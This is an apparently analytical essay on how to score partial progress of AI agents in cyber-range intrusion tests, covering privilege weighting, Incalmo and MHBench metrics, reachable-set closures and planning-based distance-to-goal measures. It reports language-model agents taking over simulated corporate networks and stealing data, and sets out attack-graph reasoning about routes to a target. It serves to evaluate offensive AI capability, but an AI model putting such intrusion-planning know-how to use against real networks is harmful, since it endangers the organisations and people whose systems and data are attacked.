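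Lippmann and colleagues had limited experience of how much their results depended on the values they chose. They expected the main recommendation to stay the same on networks where a few hosts give access to all the others, and to change more when the attacker starts inside the network. They pointed out that trying many sets of values takes little computation because the attack graph stays the same. Rescoring finished runs takes even less, so evaluators could publish the ranking under several sets of weights.

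Weights can also be calculated from the attack graph. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) finds a network's weak points using betweenness, which measures how often a privilege lies on the shortest paths from the attacker's starting points to other privileges. Betweenness could also serve as a weight in a run's score. If each arrow in the example network counts as one step, the weights are 11 for a, 7.5 for c, 1.5 for b, and 0.5 each for d and e. The workstations get zero because nothing lies beyond them. Y then scores 20.5, X 18.5 and Z 13.

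This ranks Y first without anyone judging what a host is worth, but for partly wrong reasons. Six of the 7.5 points for c come from the paths to the workstations, so the dead ends still add to the score indirectly. Betweenness also treats the password and the jump host as alternative ways to reach the database, although the attacker needs both. The goal gets a weight of zero because no path continues beyond it.

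### Similar hosts and implied privileges

A count can rise quickly when a network contains many copies of the same machine. In one test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a network of ten web servers, ten staff computers and ten databases, with one flag on each. The agent took 20 of the 30 flags but never found the way to the databases. All ten web servers had the same flaw, the keys stored on them opened the staff computers, and one default password gave full control of all 20 machines.

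Its score of 20 therefore represents one short attack repeated ten times. When a defending agent accidentally made one web server unreachable, the same attack scored 18, because the attacker also lost the staff computer behind that server. A run that took one web server, one staff computer and one database would score only 3, even though it got further into the network.

Evaluators can correct for this by giving less credit for each further host of the same kind. If the first workstation on the example network counts as 1 and each later one counts half as much as the one before, six workstations are worth 1.97. X then scores 3.97, and Y, with four privileges, scores slightly higher. If the credits instead fall more slowly (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), the workstations are worth 2.45 and X stays ahead with 4.45. Gaining a privilege never lowers the score at either rate. But the evaluator has to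 choose the rate and decide which hosts are similar. The most sensible test of similarity is whether the agent had to do anything new to take the next host.

Counting the privileges an agent has gained leads to double counting when one privilege includes another. Full control of a host, for example, includes everything a user account on it allows. An agent that breaks in as a user and then gains full control scores 2, while an agent that gains full control directly scores 1, even though both have the same power over the host.

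The difference can be much larger in a domain, a group of machines whose logins a central server manages. An attacker who fully controls that server can generally log in to every machine in the domain. Suppose a domain has 20 machines besides the central server. In one run, the attacker takes the server and stops. In another, the attacker takes the server and then logs in to the other 20 machines. The host counts are 1 and 21, although the attacker controls the same machines in both runs.

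The scorer can fix this by first adding every implied privilege to the held set, then counting each one once. Both runs then score 21. This is better than counting only privileges that don't follow from another one held. Under that method, the score of an attacker who holds five machines in the domain would drop from 5 to 1 on taking the central server, which breaks the rule that a gain never lowers the score. Lippmann and colleagues use much the same approach as the fix. When an attacker takes over a machine used for administration, they also count every host it manages as compromised, provided that the host accepts remote administration. The scorer should add only powers that come with the privilege itself, not machines that the attacker would still have to break into.

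Published scores don't always show how implied privileges were counted. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that their agent took over the whole domain in an enterprise exercise, and give its score as 11 of 13 hosts. That count alone doesn't show whether the agent took over the domain.

### Incalmo and MHBench

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these choices by counting only critical assets, which are the data files the agent has to steal or the key hosts it has to fully control. Its benchmark, MHBench, has 40 simulated company networks, each with 22 to 50 hosts and 2 to 48 critical assets. The researchers designed ten of the networks by hand, including a copy of the one that attackers broke into at the credit agency Equifax in 2017. A program generated the other 30 by connecting two to four smaller networks, marking 30% of the hosts in the internal ones as goals,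 and placing weaknesses along a route to each goal. The critical assets are data files in ten of the 40 networks and hosts in the other 30.

Each system under test made five attempts per network, with a limit of 75 minutes per attempt. Let C be the set of critical assets in a network and Gt the set that the system obtained in attempt t. The three metrics are:

- Success = 1 if at least one of the five attempts obtained at least one critical asset, and 0 otherwise;
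- Reliability = the number of attempts, from 0 to 5, that obtained at least one critical asset;
- TotalAcquisition = |G1 ∪ G2 ∪ … ∪ G5| ÷ |C|, the share of critical assets that at least one attempt obtained.

Incalmo is software that sits between a language model and the network. The model chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another host, and conventional programs carry them out. Incalmo also keeps track of the hosts and credentials gained so far. Singer and colleagues compared it with ExpertPromptShell, in which the model writes its own commands using a prompt they had prepared with a security expert. ExpertPromptShell had been the best of the earlier systems in a trial on ten of the networks. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.

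| Result over 40 networks | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with Success | 37 | 3 |
| Networks with Reliability of 5 | 28 | 0 |
| Networks with TotalAcquisition of at least 50% | 21 | 0 |
| Networks with TotalAcquisition of 100% | 9 | 0 |
| Highest TotalAcquisition in any network | 100% | 24% |

The standard for success is easy to meet. In 16 of the 37 networks where Incalmo succeeded, five attempts together obtained less than half of the critical assets. Singer and colleagues found that the model sometimes took one asset and stopped, even though Incalmo could have shown that there were more paths to explore. They defend the definition by comparing it with the practice of human testers, who count an exercise as successful once they have compromised one key asset.

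The metrics also give no credit for access on the way to an asset, because they weight every critical asset equally and everything else at zero. If the database server were the only critical asset on the example network, X, Y and Z would all score zero on all three metrics. MHBench can distinguish a run that reached a few goals from one that reached many, but, like pass-or-fail scoring, it can't distinguish between runs that reached none.

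Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested on a 30-host network from MHBench. Singer and colleagues define the network's ten databases as its critical assets. The run that collected 20 of the 30 flags reached none of those databases, so it scores 67% when counted by flags but would score zero when counted by critical assets.

The model was the same in both cases, so the gap between 37 and 3 networks comes from the software around it. Singer and colleagues tested this on ten networks by removing parts of Incalmo. Each of ten language models succeeded on six to nine networks with the complete system, but none succeeded on any network without the five broad tasks. Anthropic, where one of the researchers works, said of an earlier version of the study that some of the tools had been built with these networks in mind and that attacks on real networks would need different ones.

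Baselines using newer models have since achieved more with ordinary tools. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the Equifax network in two of five attempts with only a command line and standard security software, although it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine ranges tested. Descriptions of how much data it took differ. An Anthropic statement quoted in Schneier's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* refers to all the personal data in the simulation, while Anthropic's step-by-step comparison lists "2+ database files" out of 48. Success would be 1 under either description, but TotalAcquisition could be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

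Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, also without Incalmo, on eight MHBench networks for an hour each. These networks had 2 to 30 hosts, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from the original 40 networks. The model captured 67 of 164 flags. It took every flag in four networks, 20 of 30 in one and 8 of 25 in another, so it took none in the other two.

The model captured 41% of all flags, but its average score across the eight networks was 62%, and it captured at least one flag in 75% of them. The first figure is the lowest because it gives large networks more weight, and the model did best on small ones. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's ranges from start to finish by the spring of 2026, so the 3 of 40 result should be taken to apply to the models and tools of 2025.

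### Combining repeated runs

Language models don't act the same way every time, so evaluators often give an agent several attempts at a network. They can then report the mean score, the score of the best attempt, or the score of the union, which is everything the agent obtained in at least one attempt.

| Combined result | Hosts (of 10) | Privileges (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 5 |
| Best run | 8 | 8 |
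| Union | 9 | 11 |

If adding a privilege never lowers the score, the union scores at least as high as the best run, which scores at least as high as the mean. In the example, the union lacks only the goal. It contains both d and e, which the agent never held together, so it doesn't describe a position that any run reached. The same is true of the cumulative set of a run that loses access along the way.

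TotalAcquisition is a union, so it has the same weakness. On a network with ten critical assets, it is 100% if each of five runs takes a different pair, and also 100% if every run takes all ten. Success and Reliability are the same in both cases too, so the cases can't be distinguished by the three metrics. With five runs, the average share of assets taken per run can be anywhere from one fifth of TotalAcquisition to all of it. Incalmo reached 100% on nine networks, which guarantees only that its average run on each took at least 20% of the assets. Some single runs did take everything, including one that copied data from all 48 databases on the Equifax network in 54 minutes.

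A union across runs is still the right measure for some purposes, though it is a poor measure of what one intrusion would achieve. A company that tests its network five times and repairs every weakness found will want the complete list, regardless of which run found each weakness. Singer and colleagues value TotalAcquisition for this reason.

Success also pools five attempts, but here Reliability can be used to bound the number of successful runs. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks and in one to four attempts on nine others. It therefore had between 149 and 176 successful runs out of 200, or 74.5% to 88%, compared with the 92.5% of networks that count as successes. ExpertPromptShell had between 3 and 12 successful runs, or 1.5% to 6%, compared with 7.5% of networks. Incalmo's lead is just as clear when each run is counted separately.

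Without a figure like Reliability, pooling attempts can make the reported success rate much higher. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would have a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 67% chance in five. Chen and colleagues use the three-attempt rule (pass@3), whereas Jiang and colleagues give each model one attempt per range (pass@1), so success rates from the two benchmarks would not be comparable even if the tasks were equally hard.

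The best run's score also depends on the number of attempts, because more attempts give more chances of an unusually good one. On Dante, a commercial practice network with 27 flags, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report eight flags for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a single agent. This was the best of ten runs. Eight of the ten ended early with at most one flag because of dropped connections or stuck tools. The mean over all ten is between 0.8 and 2.4 flags, but it mostly reflects how reliable the equipment was. The fairest treatment would be to leave out the runs that the equipment cut short, give the scores of the other two, and state how many were left out.

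Evaluators can preserve more information by reporting how many runs obtained each privilege. In the example, all three runs held a, two held b, and two held c, while d, e and the workstations were each held by one run. If the weights are additive, readers can use these counts to calculate the mean score under any weights they prefer. The counts don't show which privileges a run held at the same time, so readers couldn't tell that no run had both the password and the jump host. Evaluators have to publish the set of privileges each run held to show this.

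## Scoring by what the held access makes reachable

An evaluator can score a run by its reachable set, which is everything the run holds plus everything an attacker could go on to gain from there. Counting only what a run holds leaves out that further access. On the example network, run Y could take any of the six workstations with one more action, but under such a count only run X gets points for them.

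### Connecting to a host and gaining a privilege on it

Network engineers call a host reachable if another machine can open a connection to it, but for scoring, a privilege is reachable if the attacker could go on to obtain it. For example, the attacker in run Z can connect to the database server from the jump host but can't log in without the password.

Defenders' software has to work out which connections are possible before it can work out which privileges an attacker could gain. Lippmann and colleagues' program checks whether the firewalls let each machine connect to each service on every other machine. A network of 1,000 machines with 20 services each would need 20 million checks, so the program groups machines that the firewalls treat alike. With two subnets of 200 machines each and one service per machine, grouping can reduce 160,000 checks to as few as 800.

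*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) uses separate statements for the two meanings, one that the attacker can send data to a service and one that the attacker can run programs on a host. An attacker who can connect to a vulnerable service may be able to run programs on its host, and from there can open connections that the firewalls would block from outside.

The MulVAL tool found four vulnerabilities on the workstations of a real network with about 700 users. Only one gave an outsider a way in, because the other three required a login on the machine first. The administrators could patch that one and leave the rest, whose patches would have required a restart.

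### Computing the reachable set

Given an attack graph, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Start with a set R that equals the held set H.
2. Find every privilege outside R that some action would yield, provided that R already contains everything the action requires.
3. Add those privileges to R.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until step 2 finds nothing new.

The final R is the closure of H, written cl(H). Run Z starts with a, b and e. The first round adds c, which requires only a. The second adds d and the six workstations, which all require c. The third adds g, since R now contains both d and e. The fourth adds nothing, so Z's reachable set contains all 12 privileges.

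Step 2 has to check every condition of an action. A program that only followed arrows would go from e to g and count the goal as one action away from Z, even though Z doesn't have the password.

The calculation always ends because each round except the last adds at least one privilege, and the network has a limited number of them. The order in which privileges are added doesn't affect the result as long as the attacker never loses anything. MulVAL accumulates facts in the same way, and on an ordinary 2005 PC it analysed 1,000 hosts in about 4 seconds and 2,000 in about 16. Once the graph exists, rescoring a few hundred finished runs would therefore take very little computing time.

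Lippmann and colleagues do a similar calculation on whole hosts. Their program starts at the attacker's machine and adds every vulnerable host that machine can connect to. It then does the same from each new host, never adding a host twice at the same level of access. The resulting host-compromised attack graph shows every host the attacker could take over, the level of access gained on each, and one route to it. Once the connections are known, the computing time grows at most with the square of the number of hosts.

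Scoring a run needs an attack graph whose nodes stand for conditions, such as holding a privilege or a password, rather than the common kind whose nodes stand for machines. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) sorts 70 kinds of attack graph partly by this distinction. The 2005 program could not model an attacker stealing a password on one host and using it on another host that the first can't connect to. On the example network, the password is on the file server but only the jump host leads to the database, so a graph with this limitation would leave the goal out of every run's reachable set.

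### Why every run gets the same score

X, Y and Z all have a reachable set of 12. So does a run that gained nothing, because *a* requires nothing and everything else can be reached from it.

This isn't a peculiarity of the example. Let S be the access that every run starts with. A run always holds at least S, and if it made all its gains through actions in the graph, it holds nothing outside cl(S). Adding a privilege never shrinks a closure, so

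cl(S) ⊆ cl(H) ⊆ cl(cl(S)) = cl(S)

The last equality holds because the calculation has already stopped at cl(S). Every run therefore has the same reachable set, cl(S), however much or little it achieved. If the goal can be reached from the start, every run's reachable set contains it.

The runs no longer tie if a defender closes a route during one run but not another, or if the runs begin with different access. They also stop tying if an agent finds a route missing from the graph, but they tie again once the evaluator adds that route.

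Different starting points matter a great deal on some real networks. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) studied how access spreads through shared logins in an organisation with almost 200,000 machines. An attacker who controls a machine can act as anyone logged in to it, take over the machines that person administers, and then do the same with the people logged in there. The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those with a login during an 8.5-day period. From 981 of them, an attacker could take over more than 1,000 others.

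The attacker's starting machine hardly mattered on that network, at least by this threshold (the exact counts above 1,000 are confidential). Dunagan and colleagues then removed unnecessary administrator rights and logins in ten rounds, using their software's suggestions. Afterwards, only 41 of 1,000 starting machines gave an attacker that much reach, so the choice of machine mattered far more. But runs that all begin from the same machine would still get the same score, however carefully the administrators had divided up access.

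The full reachable set doesn't depend on how well a particular attacker performed, so it gives defenders a good measure of a network but is a bad measure of a run. To compare runs on one network, the evaluator has to limit what the attacker can still do.

### Limiting the number of actions

Let Rk(H) be the set of everything the run holds, plus each privilege it could gain with at most k further actions. The evaluator chooses k. The table gives the size of this set for each run.

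| Further actions allowed | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The row for zero counts only the privileges each run already holds. One further action opens two new privileges for X (b and d), seven for Y (e and the six workstations) and one for Z (the file server account, c), which puts Y ahead of X. A second action brings Z level with X, a third puts Z ahead of X and level with Y, and after a fourth all three runs tie.

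The set lists options. Y could take any of its seven new privileges with its next action, but only one of them. Six of the seven are dead ends on workstations, and these still add to the score. But they no longer favour X, because Y gets the same credit for being able to take them as X gets for having taken them.

A limit of one action leaves out anything that takes two or more actions to reach. Z scores only 4 because the file server is the one thing it can take next, and the score excludes the seven privileges that the file server would make reachable. Setting k = 2 includes them and raises Z's score to 11.

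The total has to include the privileges already held, even though they have a score of their own. If it counted only new privileges, any run that took one more workstation would lose a point. With four actions allowed, the new privileges number 4 for X, 8 for Y and 9 for Z, which is the reverse of the order by privileges held.

Evaluators could also stop the closure calculation after k rounds, which is simpler than counting actions. The results differ slightly because one round can contain several actions. X needs four actions to reach the goal but only three rounds, since it can gain b and d in the same round. Counting rounds would suit a team of agents working in parallel.

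No value of k is obviously right, so publishing several rows of the table makes sense. The smallest k at which the goal appears is the distance to the goal, measured in actions, and can serve as a score by itself.

A limit in hours would be easier to interpret than a limit in actions. Using records of when people logged in, Dunagan and colleagues calculated how many machines an attacker could take over time from each of 100 random starting machines. They cautiously assumed that an attacker can use a person's login only at the moment it happens. From the median starting machine, an attacker could take more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days. On a cyber range, the evaluator would have to estimate how long each action takes, which would depend on the agent.

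### Limiting the attacker's skill

Before computing the closure, the evaluator can also delete from the graph any action that is too hard for the attacker. Suppose the attacker could not get from full control of the web server to the jump host. X and Y then stop at ten privileges, without e or g. Z already holds e, so it can still gain everything, including the goal.

The result depends heavily on which action the evaluator deletes:

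| Action beyond the attacker | Starting access only | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e from b | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| d from c | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| b from a | 9 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| c from a | 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 |

A score of 12 means the goal is within reach. Z alone ranks first in the top row, but it ranks last in the bottom row.

In every row, a run either ties with the starting access or reaches the goal. As before, a run that used only actions the modelled attacker could also carry out has the same closure as the starting access, so the two tie. A skill limit can separate runs only when an agent has done something the modelled attacker could not.

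The modelled attacker therefore has to be a less skilled person who takes over the agent's access, such as a criminal who buys it. Under the top row's limit, this person could gain ten privileges alone. Z's access would put the goal within reach, while the access of X and Y would add nothing. This is useful to know about an AI agent, but it is a poor guide to which run was closest to success, because Y ties with a run that did nothing even though it was only two actions from the goal.

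Choosing the skill limit is a judgement about people, and evaluators would normally ask security specialists to make it. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) reviews many methods that start from ratings of single actions and calculate the skill, cost or time that a whole attack requires. With such ratings, an evaluator could report the lowest skill level at which the goal is reachable for each run, instead of picking one level. If the step from b to e is the hardest on the network, that lowest level is lower for Z than for X and Y.

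Defenders have good reasons to ignore an attacker's skill. Lippmann and colleagues assume that an attacker will exploit any vulnerability it can connect to, whatever its skills or tools. They cite an analysis of vulnerabilities announced in the first half of 2004, which found that about 70% were easy to exploit because attack code was either available or unnecessary. If the assumption is too pessimistic, a defender patches a few machines that were safe. But an evaluator who made the same assumption would credit an agent with attacks it may be unable to carry out.

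An evaluator can also add actions to the graph. MulVAL lets its user insert imaginary flaws to test whether a network would stay secure if a new one were discovered. On a network of 1,000 hosts with 20 kinds of software, checking the flaws one at a time took 12 seconds, and checking every pair took 273 seconds. Inserting flaws could help on ranges without a planned route to the goal. If the goal isn't in any run's reachable set, the evaluator could work out how many new flaws each run would still have to find.

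### Limiting the attacker to what the agent has discovered

A third way is to count only the actions that the agent has discovered during the run. The score then depends on what the run knows as well as what it holds. Suppose the transcripts of the example runs show the following:

| Run | Discovered but not used | Reachable set | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | the password stored on the file server | a, c, d, p1 to p6 | 9 |
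| Y | the six workstations | a, b, c, d, p1 to p6 | 10 |
| Z | nothing | a, b, e | 3 |

None of the runs can reach the goal with what it has discovered. If Y had also found the jump host and learned that it leads to the database, Y's score would rise from 10 to 12 without any new privileges. Under the other limits, Y's score would be the same whether or not it had found the jump host.

The agent's discoveries set this limit, but the evaluator has to decide what counts as a discovery. As with passwords, a route should count only if the agent recognised it and the evaluator confirmed it. The unfollowed "leads" that Happe and Cito record would supply part of the evidence.

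*Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) connects coding agents to a database that stores each finding and each possible action, along with what the action requires and what it yields. The route calculation excludes unconfirmed findings. In a demonstration on an invented company network, one query returned an eight-step route to full control. The database is meant to help the agent plan, but an evaluator could also read the known actions from it and compute the closure. Dos Santos did not test how reliably a model fills in the database, and an agent that found a route but failed to record it would score too low.

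Defenders are also right to ignore whether an attacker knows about a route. Dunagan and colleagues counted routes in the organisation's records that an attacker might never have found, because an administrator can't rely on a route being hard to discover. When scoring a run, however, failing to find the route is part of what went wrong. I don't expect one graph to serve both defence and scoring without changes.

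### Errors in the attack graph

The reachable set, unlike the held set, is a prediction rather than a record of what happened, and such predictions can be poor. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared MulVAL's output with the results of two teams of security specialists who spent two days attacking 199 machines in eight made-up organisations.

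| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Machines | Taken by the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

MulVAL marked 74 machines as possible that the teams did not take. This is weak evidence against it, because the teams might have taken more of them with more time. The 34 machines that the teams took and MulVAL had marked as impossible are a clear failure. In each case, the vulnerability scanner that supplied MulVAL's data had missed the weakness the team used. Adding the missing weaknesses by hand corrected only seven of the predictions, because MulVAL also assumed that an attack from another machine gives only limited access. Accepting any level of access as a match would have predicted all 40 successes, but it would also have predicted success on most of the machines that the teams never took.

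Evaluators who build a range don't need a scanner to find the weaknesses they planted, but they can still miss unplanned ones. Newer automatic methods also miss weaknesses. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) reports on graphs that a program built for 54 capture-the-flag tasks. The graphs for 28 tasks included every kind of weakness the solution needed, while those for 24 tasks included none of them. An action missing from the graph would lower the scores of only some runs, depending on where each run stopped.

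### Evaluations of AI agents

No published evaluation of an attacking AI agent appears to score runs by their reachable sets, with or without a limit, even where the material for such a score exists. *Projecting Latent RL Actions* (2026) includes a task in which an agent sees more of the attack graph as it takes over more of the network, as a knowledge limit requires, but the score is the percentage of nodes compromised. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) includes a milestone for pinpointing an exploitable weakness before exploiting it, which gives credit for one kind of reachable gain, but only as one item in a list of milestones.

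The closest score in use, described in *BlueSTAR* (2026), measures how well a defending agent contains an attack. Part of it adds up the attacker's access, weighted by privilege level and by the host's proximity to critical systems. An engineering machine next to industrial equipment has a proximity weight of 0.9, and an ordinary workstation at the edge of the network has one of 0.1. The attacker's total falls when the defender revokes a login or isolates a host.

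Fixed proximities are easy to apply and would reduce the credit X gets for its workstations, but they can't reflect that two privileges are worth more together. The jump host would have the same weight whether or not a run also held the database password, whereas in the closure calculation, having both makes the goal reachable.

Evaluators could also measure reach by experiment. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) estimates, for two attack strategies, how likely an automated attacker called Lore is to compromise each host when nobody interrupts it. Evaluators could do the same for a failed run by restoring the network to its final state and letting an attacker continue from there many times. This wouldn't require an attack graph or a limit chosen by hand, but it would require many more runs, and the results would hold only for the attacker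 that continued them.

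## Scoring by distance to the goal

To limit how many further actions count, an evaluator has to pick a number. Distance to the goal avoids this choice, because it is the smallest limit at which the goal comes within reach. The distance D(H) is the least total cost of further actions that take an attacker from the held set H to the goal. If every action costs 1, it is simply a number of actions. Dividing it by the distance from the starting access S gives a progress score:

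progress(H) = 1 − D(H) ÷ D(S)

A run that got no closer scores 0, and a run that reached the goal scores 1. The start of the example network is six actions from the goal, and the three failed runs come out as follows:

| Run | Still to gain | Distance | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | b, d, e, g | 4 | 0.33 |
| Y | e, g | 2 | 0.67 |
| Z | c, d, g | 3 | 0.50 |

The six workstations add nothing to X's score, since no route to the goal passes through them. Progress never falls when a run gains something, and an action in the graph can't shorten the distance by more than its own weight.

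These figures equal the share of listed steps that each run completed, because all six steps are compulsory here and the attacker can make each gain in only one way. Suppose instead that the web server also holds a copy of the database administrator's password, which an attacker with full control of W can read. The shortest route is now a, b, d, e, g, which skips the file server. The start is five actions from the goal, X is still four away, and Y and Z are both two away. Progress becomes 0.2 for X and 0.6 for both Y and Z. The old step list would still penalize Z for missing the file server, whereas scoring by distance doesn't require anyone to decide which route the agent was supposed to take.

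### Actions that need two privileges at once

The obvious way to compute a distance is to find the shortest path along the arrows of the graph, as a route planner does with roads. In *Simulated Penetration Testing*, Hoffmann (2015) explains when this works for attacks. Since 2010, the company Core Security has sold software that plans attacks on a model of a network. In that model, each step of an attack starts from one host the attacker controls and adds one more, so the easiest attack on a single target is a shortest path from host to host.

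On the example network, this method fails at the last action, which needs both the password and the jump host. A path needs only one arrow into each point, so the program would find the path a, b, e, g and report a distance of four. An agent that took the first three of these actions would reach the database server without the password. The error is worse for finished runs, because Y and Z would both appear to be one action from the goal, with progress of 0.75, although Y needs two more actions and Z needs three.

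Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, have studied this problem for decades. Their programs, called planners, also describe each action by what it requires and what it changes. Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)*, point out that attack graphs in which attackers never lose access match a simplification that planners already use. The planner ignores everything an action would make false and estimates how far away the goal would then be. Planners use this estimate only to guide their search of the real problem. In these attack graphs, the simplified problem is the real one, so an evaluator can use the planners' estimates directly.

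### The maximum and additive rules

Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, define two such estimates. Let v(x) be the estimated cost of gaining x from the held set H. Then:

- v(x) = 0 if x is in H;
- otherwise, v(x) = the least value, over all actions that yield x, of the action's cost plus the combined cost of everything the action requires.

The maximum rule sets the combined distance to that of the farthest requirement, and the additive rule adds the distances of all the requirements. Under either rule, a program starts with a distance of zero for what the attacker holds and infinity for everything else, then lowers the values until they stop changing, which is quick even on large graphs.

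Both rules give the same distances from the start of the example network: 1 to a, 2 to b and c, and 3 to d and e. They differ only at the goal, where the true distance is 6. The maximum rule gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the additive rule gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

The maximum rule is too low because it counts only one of the two branches. It can never be too high, since getting both things takes at least as much effort as getting the harder one. When every action counts as 1, it gives the number of rounds needed by an attacker who can take several actions at once, so it would be the right measure for a team of agents working in parallel. The additive rule is too high because both branches begin with the user account on W, which it counts twice. Bonet and Geffner describe this as assuming that subgoals are independent.

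| Method | Start | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path along arrows | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum rule | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Additive rule | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Exact distance | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The maximum rule is worse than the additive rule for scoring runs. Under the maximum rule, a run that held only the user account on W would also be at distance 3, so X and Z get no credit for anything they did after taking that account. The additive rule gives the exact distance for all three runs, because they already hold the account it would otherwise count twice. But it overestimates the starting distance, which raises their progress to 0.43, 0.71 and 0.57. Taking the first account cuts the estimate from 7 to 5, so that one action counts as two.

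Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, illustrate the same fault with two goals that share one requirement. The additive rule gives 4, although three actions are enough. Their program instead works forward in rounds until it reaches the goal, then works backward, choosing one action for each requirement and counting each chosen action once. On the example network, this gives the correct answer of 6.

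The backward pass is fast because it never revises a choice, but this means it can miss the shortest plan. In the version of the network with two copies of the password, the attacker needs either the file server or full control of the web server to read a copy. Each is two actions from the start, so the program could pick either one. It finds the five-action plan if it picks the web server, which the attacker needs anyway, but reports six actions if it picks the file server.

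### Why the exact distance can be hard to compute

The best way to gain one privilege depends on which others the attacker has to gain, so a program can't choose a way to gain each one separately. Bonet and Geffner note that the set-covering problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list, can be rewritten as a planning problem of this kind. Set covering is NP-hard, which means the time that every known method takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

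Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether some plan has at most k actions is NP-complete, even when every action requires one condition, adds one condition and removes none. The problem becomes tractable if the number of goals also has a fixed limit. Most intrusion tests have one goal, but this doesn't help when actions have several requirements because, as Bylander explains, a single goal can then expand into many subgoals.

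These results describe the worst case, and many cyber ranges should be far from it. Once a program has picked one way to make each gain, adding up the plan's length is easy, so the search only has to cover gains that the attacker could make in more than one way. A range with ten privileges that could each be gained in two ways has 1,024 combinations, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. On a larger network, the evaluator can publish lower and upper limits on the distance instead of one number. The maximum rule gives a lower limit, and any complete plan gives an upper limit.

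### What an action costs

Counting actions gives reading a file the same weight as breaking into a well-defended server. If actions are instead weighted by difficulty, with 5 for the last action on the example network and 1 for each of the others, the start is 10 away from the goal. X, Y and Z are 8, 6 and 7 away, and their progress falls to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. A very hard last action pushes the scores of all unfinished runs towards zero but doesn't change their order, because they all still have that action ahead of them.

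Giving an earlier action more weight can change the ranking. If getting into the jump host has a weight of 5 and every other action has a weight of 1, the start is again 10 away, but Z is now 3 away, so its progress is 0.7. Y stays at 0.4 and X at 0.2. Y is ahead of Z exactly when the jump host's weight is less than the combined weight of the file server and the password. No choice of weights puts X ahead of Y, since Y has everything useful that X has.

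Speicher and colleagues suggest measuring costs in time or money. They give an attack on a known vulnerability a cost of 1 and allow a higher cost for a flaw the attacker would have to buy or discover. Cost estimates can come from several sources, each with its own weakness.

Evaluators estimate expert hours by timing professionals on the range or asking them for estimates. A result such as "the run stopped three expert hours from the goal" is easy to understand. But figures from a handful of professionals may vary widely, and an agent may be slow at something that people do quickly.

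Enoch and colleagues describe time to compromise as a measure of how quickly an attacker can penetrate a network. It can be modeled instead of timed directly. McQueen and colleagues estimate it for a machine from the number of its known vulnerabilities and an assumed level of attacker skill. This estimate is easy to compute for many hosts, but its accuracy depends on the model. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs* (Abraham and Nair, 2015) defines a related measure taken from exercises with human attackers. This is the mean time to breach, the total time a team spends breaking in divided by the number of breaches. If an evaluator assigned this average to every action, the total would be the number of actions multiplied by a constant.

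An action's cost can also be calculated from its probability of success, p, as −ln(p), the negative natural logarithm. An action that is certain to succeed has a cost of 0, one that succeeds half the time has a cost of 0.69, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time has a cost of 2.30. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the distance to the goal is now the total cost of the plan most likely to succeed at every step. Suppose every action on the example network succeeds 90% of the time except the last, which succeeds 20% of the time. The chance of reaching the goal without a failed action is 12% from the start, 15% from X's position, 18% from Y's and 16% from Z's. Progress is therefore 0.10 for X, 0.20 for Y and 0.15 for Z.

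This calculation assumes that successes are independent. Kordy and colleagues found that methods for calculating attack probabilities usually need assumptions of this kind, whereas costs and times can often be combined without them. Hoffmann considers independence doubtful because two attacks may depend on the same software configuration, so the success of one makes the other more likely to succeed. Repeated attempts are not independent either, since an attack that failed because the target has the wrong configuration will fail every time. Hoffmann therefore recommends a model that allows each attack only once per target.

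The probabilities often come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In the worked example by Enoch and colleagues, each host's probability of compromise is its CVSS score divided by ten. Two of the routes to the target pass through three hosts each. One has a total cost of 17.2 and an 11% chance of success, and the other has a total cost of 18.9 and a 14% chance. The higher-cost route is more likely to succeed because the example assumes higher costs for hosts with higher CVSS scores, which are also the easiest to compromise.

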